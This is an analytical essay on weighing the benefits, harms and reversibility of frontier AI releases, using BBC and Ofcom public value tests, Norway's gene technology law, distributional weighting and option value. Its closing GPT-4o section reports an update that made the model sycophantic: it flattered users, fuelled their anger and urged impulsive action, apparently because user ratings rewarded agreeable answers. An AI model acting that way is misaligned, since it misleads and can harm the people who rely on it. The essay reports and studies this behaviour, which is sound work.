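In May 2008, BBC managers proposed adding video news, sport and weather to the BBC's local websites in 60 areas, with five more services in Welsh. They planned to employ about 400 people and spend £68 million over the first four years, according to *BBC Plans for Local Video Rejected* (Prosser, 2009). Local newspapers were losing print readers and advertising and had started building up their own websites, so they saw the plan as a serious threat.

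Ofcom's *Market Impact Assessment of the BBC's Local Video Service* (2008) shows how much evidence went into one side of the comparison. Ofcom had no useful trial to rely on, so it commissioned a survey of 2,373 people, who watched a short clip about the service and said whether they would use it. Of those with broadband at home, 47 percent said they definitely or probably would. People tend to overstate their interest in something new, and Ofcom used a wide range of estimates, from 2.1 million to 8 million users by 2013/14.

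It then estimated how much revenue newspapers would lose compared with a future in which the BBC stayed out. The third column below uses the publishers' own assumptions about how many readers they would lose.

| Revenue lost in 2013/14 | Ofcom's low estimate | Ofcom's high estimate | Publishers' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed local and regional newspapers | £1.9 million (0.1%) | £86 million (2.8%) | £152 million (5%) |
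| Their websites | £0.1 million (0.1%) | £8 million (1.9%) | £61 million (15%) |

Ofcom based its conclusions on its own two estimates, since the publishers had no direct evidence for theirs. It was also wary of the BBC's research, because one report for BBC managers implied that local news websites would lose 11 percent of their audience, while another, using the same survey data, implied a gain of 2 percent. Ofcom's own estimate of how many readers would switch was also very uncertain, because only 82 of the likely users in its survey regularly read a local newspaper's website.

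Ofcom expected commercial services to lose no more than about 4 percent of their annual revenue. It worried more that publishers would stop investing in online news if they had to compete with the BBC, an effect it could not quantify. Ofcom considered delaying the launch until advertising recovered, or setting the BBC a target for sending visitors to commercial sites, but decided that neither would do enough. It wrote that the outcome should depend on whether the Trust found strong public value.

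The BBC Trust provisionally refused permission for the BBC's online local video news service in November 2008 and confirmed the refusal in February 2009. According to The Independent's *BBC Trust rejects online local video news service*, the Trust thought the improvement for the public would not justify either the spending or the harm to commercial media. As Prosser summarises the Trust's reasons, the service would add little for the people the BBC was already serving badly. Some people on low incomes or in remote places had no broadband. Younger people wanted things like cinema listings, which the BBC didn't provide, and older people would go on using television, radio and newspapers.

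Some people suspected that the newspapers had lobbied harder. An official of the broadcasting union Bectu said the Trust was "beholden to commercial interests". Diane Coyle, the trustee who chaired the committee responsible, replied in a letter that the main reason was evidence that people wanted better local news on radio and television, not online (quoted in Slattery, 2008, *It was public wot won it says BBC*). Coyle was defending a decision the Trust had already made, and in a statement published by Press Gazette the Trust had also pointed out that newspapers could now invest without fear of the BBC. But Ofcom's report gives her account some support, because it left the result to depend on public value.

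The iPlayer and local video both threatened competitors, so harm alone doesn't explain why only the iPlayer went ahead. The Trust could remove the iPlayer's most damaging features and keep most of what viewers wanted. It couldn't do this with local video, because the newspapers' problem was the BBC's presence in their market. Local video also offered the public less. If the Trust had approved any service that cost competitors less than, say, 5 percent of their revenue, local video might well have passed.

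High demand was not enough for approval either. Nearly half of broadband users expected to watch local video, but the Trust was asking whether the service would reach underserved people.

Nobody can say for certain that the Trust was right, because we can't observe what the refused service would have achieved, and local newspapers might have struggled or recovered for reasons unrelated to the BBC. The two cases are good evidence that officials can use a public value test to decide whether something should launch, but much weaker evidence that the test improves their decisions.

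### What replaced the test

A new Charter abolished the Trust in 2017. The BBC's own board now carries out a "public interest test" on any material change to its services, and under the BBC's agreement with the UK Government, the change can go ahead only if Ofcom also allows it. According to Ofcom's *Proposed changes to the BBC's public service activities*, the board must show that the BBC has taken reasonable steps to avoid unnecessary harm to competition and that the public value "justifies any remaining adverse impact".

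The iPlayer went through this process in 2019, when the BBC wanted to keep most programmes available for 12 months instead of 30 days. According to Ofcom's *First consultation on proposed changes to BBC iPlayer*, the BBC had considered an earlier set of changes too minor to need a test, but Ofcom had overruled it. Ofcom's *BBC iPlayer Competition Assessment* (2019) puts the likely increase in iPlayer viewing by 2020 at between 21 and 52 percent. Ofcom concluded that the public value justified the harm to competition and let the BBC go ahead with conditions.

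Those conditions dealt partly with the benefits. Ofcom was concerned that the BBC had given only a limited explanation of how it would ensure it delivered the promised public value, so it required the BBC to set up a revised way of measuring performance by the end of the year and to track which programmes were available and how much people watched them. Competitors had also complained that the BBC published too few details for them to comment properly, and Ofcom agreed there had been failings.

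Since December 2025, Ofcom has been able to approve a material change without doing its own competition assessment if it thinks the BBC's test has dealt with the issues, according to Ofcom's *Assessing the impact of proposed changes to the BBC's public service activities*. This saves time, but it makes Ofcom rely more on the BBC's work. Ofcom distrusted the BBC's figures in 2008 and criticised its work in 2019.

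Despite its new name, the public interest test still depends on public value, and Ofcom described the old public value test as a way to find out whether a service would be in "the wider public interest". Both tests end in permission or refusal. An account and a yes-or-no test can therefore be two stages of one procedure, in which the account provides the reasons for the test's decision. The decision can also differ for each part of a proposal. In a single test in 2015, the BBC Trust let the youth channel BBC Three move online but refused a channel that would have repeated BBC One an hour later, as TVBEurope's *BBC Three to go online; BBC One +1 launch fails; iPlayer update* describes.

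But the BBC's version was narrower than Moore's account. The harms it covered were mainly lost revenue and investment, and it had no separate lines for justice or the use of state authority.

### Norway's test for modified organisms

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 covers products with physical risks. Before anyone can release a genetically modified organism, such as a crop, the authorities must be satisfied that it won't harm health or the environment. They must also give considerable weight to whether the release will benefit society and promote sustainable development, and its use must be ethically justifiable. In the European Union, approval depends mainly on safety.

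In Norway, an applicant cannot offset an organism's dangers with large benefits, because safety is a condition of approval. But the authorities can refuse a safe organism that is of no use to anyone. A threshold system like OpenAI's gives the company no equivalent reason to withhold a model.

The main difficulty is that "benefit to society" is vague. The act does not specify how large the benefit must be or whether it has to reach Norwegians. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, which advises the government, tried to make the term usable by breaking it into questions, such as whether there is demand for the product, whether it helps solve a social problem and whether a better alternative exists.

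In practice, the benefit required may be small when the risk is small. Norway has allowed the sale of imported cut carnations modified to have purple flowers, although a new flower colour is not a major benefit to society. Refusals are harder to interpret because objections about benefit tend to come with objections about the environment or pesticides. Norway's record is therefore weaker evidence than the local video case that a lack of benefit can decide the result. A government-appointed committee reviewed the law in 2023, and its members disagreed about how far to relax it for newer methods of gene editing.

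### What would carry over to AI

The division of work is probably the most useful part of the BBC's process to copy. One body assessed the benefits, another assessed the harm, and both had to publish their reasoning before the final decision. BBC managers had research that drew conflicting conclusions from the same data, and an AI developer estimating the benefits of its own model would have at least as much freedom to choose between conclusions. A regulator could also assess a model's features separately, as the Trust did with series stacking. It might allow general release but let only selected users use the model to find software flaws.

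Other parts of the process would be harder to copy. The Trust dealt with a single applicant, and when it refused local video, no other organisation was about to launch the same thing with public money. If a regulator refused one AI model, a competitor might soon release a similar one. The public would then lose less from the refusal but also gain less protection.

Ofcom could also identify whom to study, including about 1,290 local and regional newspapers and 336 local commercial radio stations, and could explain the new service to the public in a short video. Even so, its high estimate of the loss to printed newspapers was about 45 times its low one. The range for a frontier model would be even wider, because people use such a model for thousands of purposes, many of them unforeseen at launch. The local video test took about nine months from proposal to final decision, far longer than the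 few weeks between OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and its next system card.

Both the BBC and its competitors could survive a mistake. If the Trust was wrong to refuse local video, people went without some online news clips, and the BBC could apply again, as Ofcom had suggested it might. If the Trust was wrong about the iPlayer, it could tighten the conditions. Ofcom could accept a very uncertain estimate because, even at the high end, printed newspapers would lose less than 3 percent of their revenue. For an AI model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the high estimate could be thousands of deaths.

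## How can gains to some people be weighed against harms to others?

Releasing a frontier model usually brings small gains to many people and larger losses to fewer. An assessor can convert both into money and add them up. But the total depends on what would have happened without the release, and on whether a dollar counts equally no matter who gains or loses it. Some effects, such as the violation of a right, have no obvious price.

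### Drawing up the account

Moore lists what an account should include but gives little guidance on how to fill it in. Officials who appraise roads, hospitals and regulations have more detailed procedures, such as the one in the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026). That procedure comes from welfare economics, a tradition Moore criticised for adding up individual gains and losses, but it also covers justice, security and effects that nobody can price. An assessor could follow much the same steps for an AI model.

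The assessor first lists the groups affected, which might include the model's users, people whose jobs it changes, people whom criminals might use it to harm, and the public services that would deal with the consequences. The person who uses the model may not keep the gain. If a freelance translator works twice as fast but competition halves her prices, her clients gain instead. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers a similar problem, that benefits in one market can spread to others. For example, a new railway station may benefit landlords by raising rents.

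The next step is to choose a baseline, a description of what would happen without the release. The UK government calls this "business as usual" and warns analysts that it does not mean doing nothing, because people will pursue their aims in other ways. If users could get 90% of the help they want from a model already on sale, analysts should credit the new model with only the remaining 10%.

The assessor then records each effect in money if possible, in other numbers if not, and in words if it can't be quantified. The assessor leaves out the cost of training the model, because the developer has already spent that money and can't recover it by holding the model back.

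The assessor should next account for uncertainty by giving each important figure a central estimate and a range. The assessor should also reduce the expected benefits, since people tend to be too optimistic about projects they propose. It helps to calculate "switching values", which show how far a figure would have to move to change the result.

Finally, the assessor weighs the options against each other. The UK government tells analysts not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a set threshold, since the ratio leaves out everything they could not value in money.

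### Young workers and the attribution problem

Effects on jobs can be hard to enter in a public value account. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the paper found no evidence of widespread job losses.

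An assessor couldn't count the full 19 percent as harm from AI, because AI may not have caused all of it. When the team published its first version in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But they acknowledge that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in their data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, they write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible.

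Even a firm estimate of AI's effect would not isolate the effect of one model. Several companies released one model after another over those three and a half years, and the economists' payroll data don't show which model an employer used, or whether it used one at all. Their main measure rates how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by language models in general. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that several other prominent studies also compare job trends with occupations' exposure to AI.

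To attribute job losses to a single release, an assessor would need to know which tasks the model can do that earlier ones couldn't, and how many employers would hire fewer people as a result. The assessor would also have to guess how soon a competitor would release a model with the same abilities. If that would happen within six months, most of the job losses after that point would have happened anyway, and the release would be responsible mainly for making them happen sooner.

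The research can still help an assessor decide whom to list. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, so many of those who lose out may be people who never got a first job and don't know why. They are unlikely to complain to the developer, so an assessor could easily leave them out of the account.

### Baselines and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate it. The modellers use historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement to estimate how likely each step of a harmful scenario would be without language models. They then estimate the risk with language models, and the difference is the marginal risk. If criminals would carry out 100 attacks a year without the models and 130 with them, the models add 30 attacks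 a year. The method doesn't apply in the same way to a scenario in which humans lose control of an AI system, since that could not happen without AI.

Judging a release by the risk it adds makes sense for a single decision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds very little risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. It also says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what already exists.

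Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some use human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others use their own previous model or their competitors' models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies' frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify deploying a model by comparing it with competitors' models, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

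But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose three companies have equally capable models. Releasing any one of them would lead to 30 extra attacks a year, and releasing a second or third would add no more. Each company reasons that the other two will go ahead anyway, so its own release makes no difference. All three release their models and the 30 attacks happen, but the harms in their three accounts add up to zero.

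Risk can also build up gradually. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if ten companies each increase the risk by 1 percent in a month, the total risk rises by about 10 percent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to slowly boiling a frog, but adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses particular concern about open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once people have copied them.

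An assessor could deal with part of this problem by using two baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available, and recommends that developers state which they are using. Reporting against both would show how much risk one release adds and how far total risk has risen. A company could not decide what to do from the second figure alone, but that figure would give governments a reason to negotiate a joint limit.

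The account should also measure benefits against the same baseline as harms. If competitors' models would cause the same attacks anyway, they would probably provide most of the same tutoring and programming help. In the three-company example, the third release adds almost no harm or benefit. Almost any release will look good if the developer measures its harms against competitors' products and its benefits against a world without AI.

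### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and expects a competitor to release a similar one a year later. The account covers the difference the release makes in that year. Fifty million users gain $40 each, after paying for the service. A hundred thousand workers lose $8,000 each, and 1,000 people suffer severe harm, such as serious fraud or injury, which the assessor values at $500,000 per person. The figures are invented, and they leave out the developer's profits and any chance of a catastrophe, which could outweigh everything else.

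The users gain $2 billion in total, the workers lose $800 million and the severely harmed lose $500 million. The net gain is $700 million, so the release looks worthwhile.

That sum treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. But an extra $1,000 usually matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, and a distributional weight adjusts for this. The weight for each group is

*weight = (group's income ÷ median income)*<sup>−1.3</sup>

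Suppose users earn 1.5 times the median income, the workers earn 0.7 times the median, and the people who suffer severe harm earn the median.

| Group | Unweighted effect | Income ÷ median | Weight | Weighted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million users | +$2,000 million | 1.5 | 0.59 | +$1,181 million |
| 100,000 workers | −$800 million | 0.7 | 1.59 | −$1,272 million |
| 1,000 people severely harmed | −$500 million | 1.0 | 1.00 | −$500 million |
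| **Net** | **+$700 million** | | | **−$591 million** |

The weights turn a gain of $700 million into a loss of about $590 million, without any change in what happens to anyone.

The exponent sets how quickly a dollar loses value as income rises. At 0, every dollar counts equally, and at 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income. The UK government's February 2026 guidance uses 1.3 and requires analysts to show weighted results beside unweighted ones. However, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) uses 1.0 for a closely related quantity, how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer over time, and cites estimates as high as 1.5. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury that is not itself Treasury policy, puts the plausible range at 1 to 1.5 and recommends 1.25 for both purposes.

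In this example, every exponent in that range gives a net loss, which is about $310 million with an exponent of 1, $545 million with 1.25 and $777 million with 1.5. The result becomes positive only if the exponent is below about 0.68.

The assumptions about income matter more. If users earned less than about 1.1 times the median, the release would show a weighted gain even with an exponent of 1.3. A group's median income can also hide large differences within the group. Suppose five million of the 50 million users live in poor countries, earn a tenth of the median, and also gain $40 each. Each of their dollars would have a weight of about 20, and the net result would rise to a gain of about $3.3 billion. The British guidance avoids this by counting only effects on UK residents. Anyone assessing a model used worldwide would have to decide whether to count foreigners and whose median income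 to use.

The formula also doesn't fit the third group well, because it was designed for changes in income and their losses include injuries. If these people earned 1.5 times the median, the same injuries would count for 41 percent less, which few people would accept as a measure of how bad an injury is. An assessor could reasonably weight only the financial gains and losses and give each injury the same value regardless of income.

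Many economists would avoid distributional weights. They would choose the option with the largest unweighted total and leave governments to redistribute through taxes and benefits. In the example, the users could compensate everyone who loses for $26 each and still keep $14. With that compensation, the weighted result would be a gain of about $413 million, assuming that money can make up for the severe harm. So the weighted loss is a reason to object to the release without compensation, but not necessarily to the release itself. However, someone would have to collect the money and identify the workers who lost a job, or never got one, because of a particular model, and identifying them is hard.

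### The cost of waiting

Delaying a release also causes losses, and the account should include them. For this reason, the UK government tells analysts not to count the effects of business as usual as zero.

Suppose the developer in the example waits three months to do more testing, the competitor's release date stays the same, and all the effects build up evenly over the year. Users lose a quarter of their gain, or $500 million, while workers avoid $200 million of losses and $125 million of severe harm doesn't happen. The delay therefore has a net cost of $175 million, before counting any benefit from the testing. The model would still cause $375 million of severe harm in the remaining nine months, and testing would have to prevent a little under half of that to offset the net cost of the delay.

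The distributional weights reverse this result too. The users' loss counts as about $295 million and the workers' saving as $318 million. The delay would then bring a net gain of about $148 million even if the testers found nothing, because the weighted harms of the release as a whole exceed its weighted benefits.

The people harmed by waiting may not be typical users. Most people could put up with three more months of slightly worse software, but a seriously ill patient might not live to benefit from a treatment that researchers discover three months later. An assessor should list such patients separately instead of including them in an average gain of $40.

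### Effects that resist a common unit

In the unweighted account, severe harm to one person cancels out a $40 gain for each of 12,500 users. Some people would reject that comparison whatever dollar values were used. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians treat society as if it were a single person, who can sensibly accept a loss in one part of life for a gain in another. When the gains and losses fall on different people, a higher total does not by itself compensate those who lose. The objection is strongest when the loss violates a right, since many rights exist to protect people from being outvoted or outbid.

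Harms to dignity are also hard to price. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image might accept settlement money, but that does not show they would have agreed to the image beforehand. The amount people ask for or can pay also depends partly on their wealth, so pricing the harm this way could give less weight to a poor person's humiliation than to a rich person's.

Concentration of power is hard to put a value on for a different reason. Suppose a release gives one company or government much more control over what people read, or over the software that public services depend on. The loss is spread across everyone and may appear only years later, when people try to oppose a decision and find that they can't. A release that weakens the elections and public debate that Moore's method relies on would also damage citizens' means of judging the rest of the account.

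*Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) argues that technical fixes alone cannot resolve conflicts such as fairness against efficiency or privacy against equity. It describes the EU's fundamental rights impact assessments as making human dignity a threshold for regulation. A threshold removes the need to put a price on dignity, but someone still has to decide which violations are serious enough to cross it.

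Switching values can help when an effect has no agreed price but doesn't rule out a release outright. If the release would also reduce the privacy of ten million people, the loss would have to be worth more than $70 to each of them to outweigh the unweighted gain of $700 million. People can discuss whether the loss is that large without knowing its exact value.

### Three ways to avoid a single sum of money

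**Multi-criteria scoring** compares options by scores instead of money. An assessor scores each option on several criteria, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, use this method to measure how far five families of AI models resemble public goods. Their criteria are how many people can use the models without congestion, how open the models are, and whether their side effects are good or bad. With equal weights, Meta's Llama comes first with 0.77 and Alibaba's Qwen second with 0.63. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a policymaker who cared most about openness might put Qwen first. If openness gets 60 percent of the weight and the other two criteria 20 percent each, Qwen scores 0.78 and Llama 0.76.

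The index shows that scoring is feasible, but it measures whether a model is widely available more than whether its release was justified. It also lets high capacity offset harmful side effects. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, suggests preventing this with hard limits. An institution would maximise a weighted sum of benefits minus expected harm, but only among options that respect the law, people's rights and safety, so no score could make up for breaking one of these limits. The framework is theoretical, and Sarker has not tested it in a real organisation.

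**Drug regulators** often set out benefits and risks side by side without adding them up. The US Food and Drug Administration uses a table with four rows: the condition a drug treats, the treatments already available, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each row, officials record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. The European Medicines Agency uses an "effects table" to compare patients on the drug with a control group. It lists the main good and bad effects in their own units, such as months of survival or the percentage of patients with a serious infection.

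For the model in the worked example, officials would write "50 million users gain about $40 each" and "1,000 people suffer severe harm" on separate lines and then explain their decision. A reader who disagreed could see whether they disputed the evidence or the importance of an effect. The assessor would also have to state a baseline to fill in the row for existing treatments.

The comparison with medicine has limits. A new drug usually goes through trials with control groups, which nobody can run for a model's effect on the whole labour market. More importantly, a patient who takes a drug normally gets both the benefit and the risk, and can refuse the drug. The 1,000 people harmed in the example may never have used the model. A table for AI would therefore need separate lines for each group, and whoever prepares it would need to explain why the people who bear the risk should accept it.

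**Bozeman's criteria for public value failure** work as a checklist. He published a list of seven in 2002 and later developed it. They describe ways in which a market can fail the public even when it is efficient, so they can catch problems that a positive total hides. Applied to a frontier release, they might look like this:

| Sign of public value failure | Possible example in an AI release |
|---|---|
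| People have no effective way to express and combine their values | A company decides before legislators or the public have discussed the model |
| Private firms do something that should be reserved to government | A company uses the model to attack foreign hackers |
| Benefit hoarding, in which a group keeps benefits that should reach the public | Large firms have long exclusive access to a tool that others need for their security |
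| Too few providers of an essential service | Nobody helps small hospitals fix the flaws the model finds |
| Short time horizons | Employers stop training beginners and later run short of experienced staff |
| Treating irreplaceable things as if money could replace them | A company offers compensation for leaked medical records that patients can't make private again |
| Threats to subsistence or human dignity | People use the model to make degrading images of others |

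The evidence about young workers fits the entry on short time horizons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. If employers hire fewer beginners, fewer people will get that practice. Each employer saves money now, but none pays the full cost of a shortage of experienced workers ten years later. A one-year account would include only the savings, because the shortage would develop after the period it covers.

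Benefit hoarding is harder to judge. Giving security teams a model before everyone else can be a sensible precaution in the first month but hoarding a year later. An assessor applying the criterion has to ask when access will widen and who is still waiting, but the criterion sets no threshold for when a delay becomes hoarding.

Dignity can override efficiency in a way that a weighted sum does not allow. Bozeman gives the example of selling human organs. A desperate seller and a sick buyer may both agree to the deal, and an economist might find that both are better off, but many societies still forbid it. Before considering how much users would pay for an image generator, an assessor could likewise insist that the developer block it from producing sexual images of real people.

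Of the three, the drug regulators' table is probably the best main record, because it keeps different harms visible and doesn't require a price for each. Below the table, the assessor could add up the ordinary financial effects, with and without distributional weights, and could use Bozeman's list to check for anything the table omits. Multi-criteria scoring is more useful for comparing many similar options than for deciding on one release, because its final score hides the disagreements that matter most.

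### Can an assessor reach any verdict?

An account is easier to manipulate than a fixed threshold, and distributional weights make it easier still. A developer that favours release could leave out the weights and report a gain of $700 million, while a critic could choose an exponent of 1.5 and report a loss of $777 million. Both would have followed a respectable method, and the calculations might make their opinions look more objective than they are.

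A defender of the method can reply that anyone can test published weights by putting a different exponent into the formula and seeing whether the verdict changes. Readers can also compare decisions, so a regulator that uses 1.3 for one company's model and 0.5 for another's will have to explain the difference. The regulator could fix its weights before it sees the estimates for a particular release, which would make it harder to choose weights that produce the result it wants. Sarker adds that institutions should document who approved the weights and review them regularly, though who has the right to set them is a question of legitimacy.

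This reply works well for the weights but less well for decisions about what to include, because a reader can easily change a published exponent but may not notice that a group is missing. In the worked example, an assessor could leave out the workers on the grounds that nobody can reliably attribute their losses to one model. The weighted result would change from a loss of $591 million to a gain of $681 million, a much bigger difference than any choice of exponent between 1 and 1.5 would make.

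The assessor should therefore publish a list of the effects left out, with the reasons, and show the result with and without any that could change the verdict. For the workers, that would mean at least three versions of the account, which count all, part and none of their losses against the release. If the evidence supports counting at most a fifth of the losses, the weighted result with that fifth included is a gain of about $426 million, and readers can then debate whether a fifth is right.

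## How much should it count that a release can be undone?

A developer can change or withdraw a model after release if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the weights, because other people then have copies. An account that only adds up a year of expected gains and losses would give the same result in both cases, even though the developer in the first case could stop the losses after a month.

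Correctability is how far, how fast and at what cost people can reverse a release and its effects. An assessor can break it into four questions:

1. Can anyone see the harm?
2. Can the developer withdraw access to the model?
3. Can anyone repair the effects?
4. How long does each of these take?

A release can do well on one question and badly on another. A company might notice a wave of fraud within a day and shut out the fraudsters within an hour, but the victims may never get their money back. Harm usually grows until someone acts, so being able to remove a model in an hour hardly helps if nobody notices the fault for two years.

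These questions follow a definition by David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied how societies control technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his view that a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs that they can soon eliminate.

### Collingridge's dilemma

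In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that anyone trying to control a technology faces a dilemma. Early on, people can change the technology easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution and leaded petrol. Today the problems are obvious, but change is hard because so much depends on cars.

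Collingridge thought trying to predict a new technology's effects was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions they could correct later. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* says this includes keeping several technical options available and preferring many small units to a few large ones. A hospital that can switch between three companies' models loses little if one model becomes unavailable. But a hospital that has built its record-keeping around a single model may have to keep using it even after finding a fault.

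Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. If mistakes are unpredictable, they might turn out to be trivial, and the money spent preparing for them would be wasted. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a treatment for AIDS, a faster and less flexible approach may be more reasonable.

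But Croy also thinks complete ignorance is rare. People could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908. A new frontier model is probably closer to the electric car, since it does many of the same things as the model before it. An assessor can often roughly estimate the chance that a release will go badly, which is enough to put a value on being able to reverse it.

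### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions that people can't reverse, such as building on wilderness. They showed that there is an extra reason to wait if people will learn more about the consequences later. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

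Suppose a new model is good with a probability of 0.9 and bad with a probability of 0.1. A good model is worth +10 to the public in each of two periods, and a bad one is worth −60. Nobody knows at the start which it is, but everyone will know by the end of the first period. On average, a period of release is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. The developer has three options:

| Option | First period | Second period | Total |
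|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdraw if bad | +3 | +9 | **+12** |
| Wait, then release only if good | 0 | +9 | **+9** |
| Release permanently | +3 | +3 | **+6** |

The second period is worth 9 in the first two rows because the public gets the good model nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. Under a permanent release, the public is stuck with the bad model that tenth time. All three options would pass a net-benefit test, which requires only that benefits exceed harms, even though the permanent release is worth half as much as the release the developer can withdraw.

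An assessor who ignored learning would value waiting at 3, the average for one period, and would prefer the permanent release. Learning raises the value of waiting to 9, and the difference of 6 is the quasi-option value. The argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since these totals are simple averages.

The ranking depends on how likely the model is to be bad. If that chance were 1 percent, a release the developer can withdraw would be worth 19.2, a permanent release 18.6 and waiting only 9.9. Being able to withdraw the release would then add little, and waiting would give up most of a period's benefits. In this example, waiting beats a permanent release only if the chance of a bad model is above about 7.7 percent.

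The result also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which the information arrives whether or not the project goes ahead. A developer can learn some things about a model by testing it privately, but many effects of a technology become evident only after people use it on a large scale, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. If the developer learned nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth 3, and even a permanent release would be better. If private tests caught half of all bad models, waiting and permanent release would each be worth 6. A release that the developer can withdraw avoids this problem because it produces the information while leaving time to act on it.

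### GPT-4o

OpenAI put its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT in May 2024. It has since made one very fast correction to the model, and it partly reversed a decision to remove it.

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early explanation. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check.

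Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI launched it and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason in September 2026.

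This was a good result on the first two questions about correctability, but the rollback may not have repaired all the harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that sycophantic replies can cause distress, and puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas. If the update had led only one in 100,000 of those users to make a bad decision about their health or a relationship, that would be 5,000 people, and restoring the old model would not have reversed their decisions.

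OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. In January 2026 the company accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on one setting and did not restore it until 4 February, more than three weeks later. That error was minor, but it suggests that faults that are hard to notice can last much longer than obvious ones, even when the developer has full control of the model.

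When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that there was no notice period and found that many users were very unhappy about losing GPT-4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Plus subscribers could keep using it (quoted in Willison, 2025). VentureBeat reported that within a week of the launch GPT-4o was again a standard option for all paying users, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Users on the free plan did not get GPT-4o back.

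OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then it had built more warmth into newer models, and only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Even so, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were "revolting", partly because they found the newer model cold. The 0.1 percent figure also doesn't measure demand among people on the free plan, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, so even this retirement was incomplete.

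OpenAI withdrew the April update after a few days, and people could go back to a version they already knew. By August they had been using GPT-4o for 15 months. This is Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale, made harder because some users were attached to the agreeable manner that critics considered a fault. The comparison is limited because OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August to simplify its product, not to respond to an emergency. It might have resisted the complaints if the model had been dangerous.

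The account should include the harm that withdrawing a model does to users who have come to rely on it. If withdrawing a bad model in the two-period example causes its users a loss of 30, the value of the release falls from 12 to 9, which is no better than waiting. If the loss were more than 60, the developer would do less damage by leaving the bad model in place.

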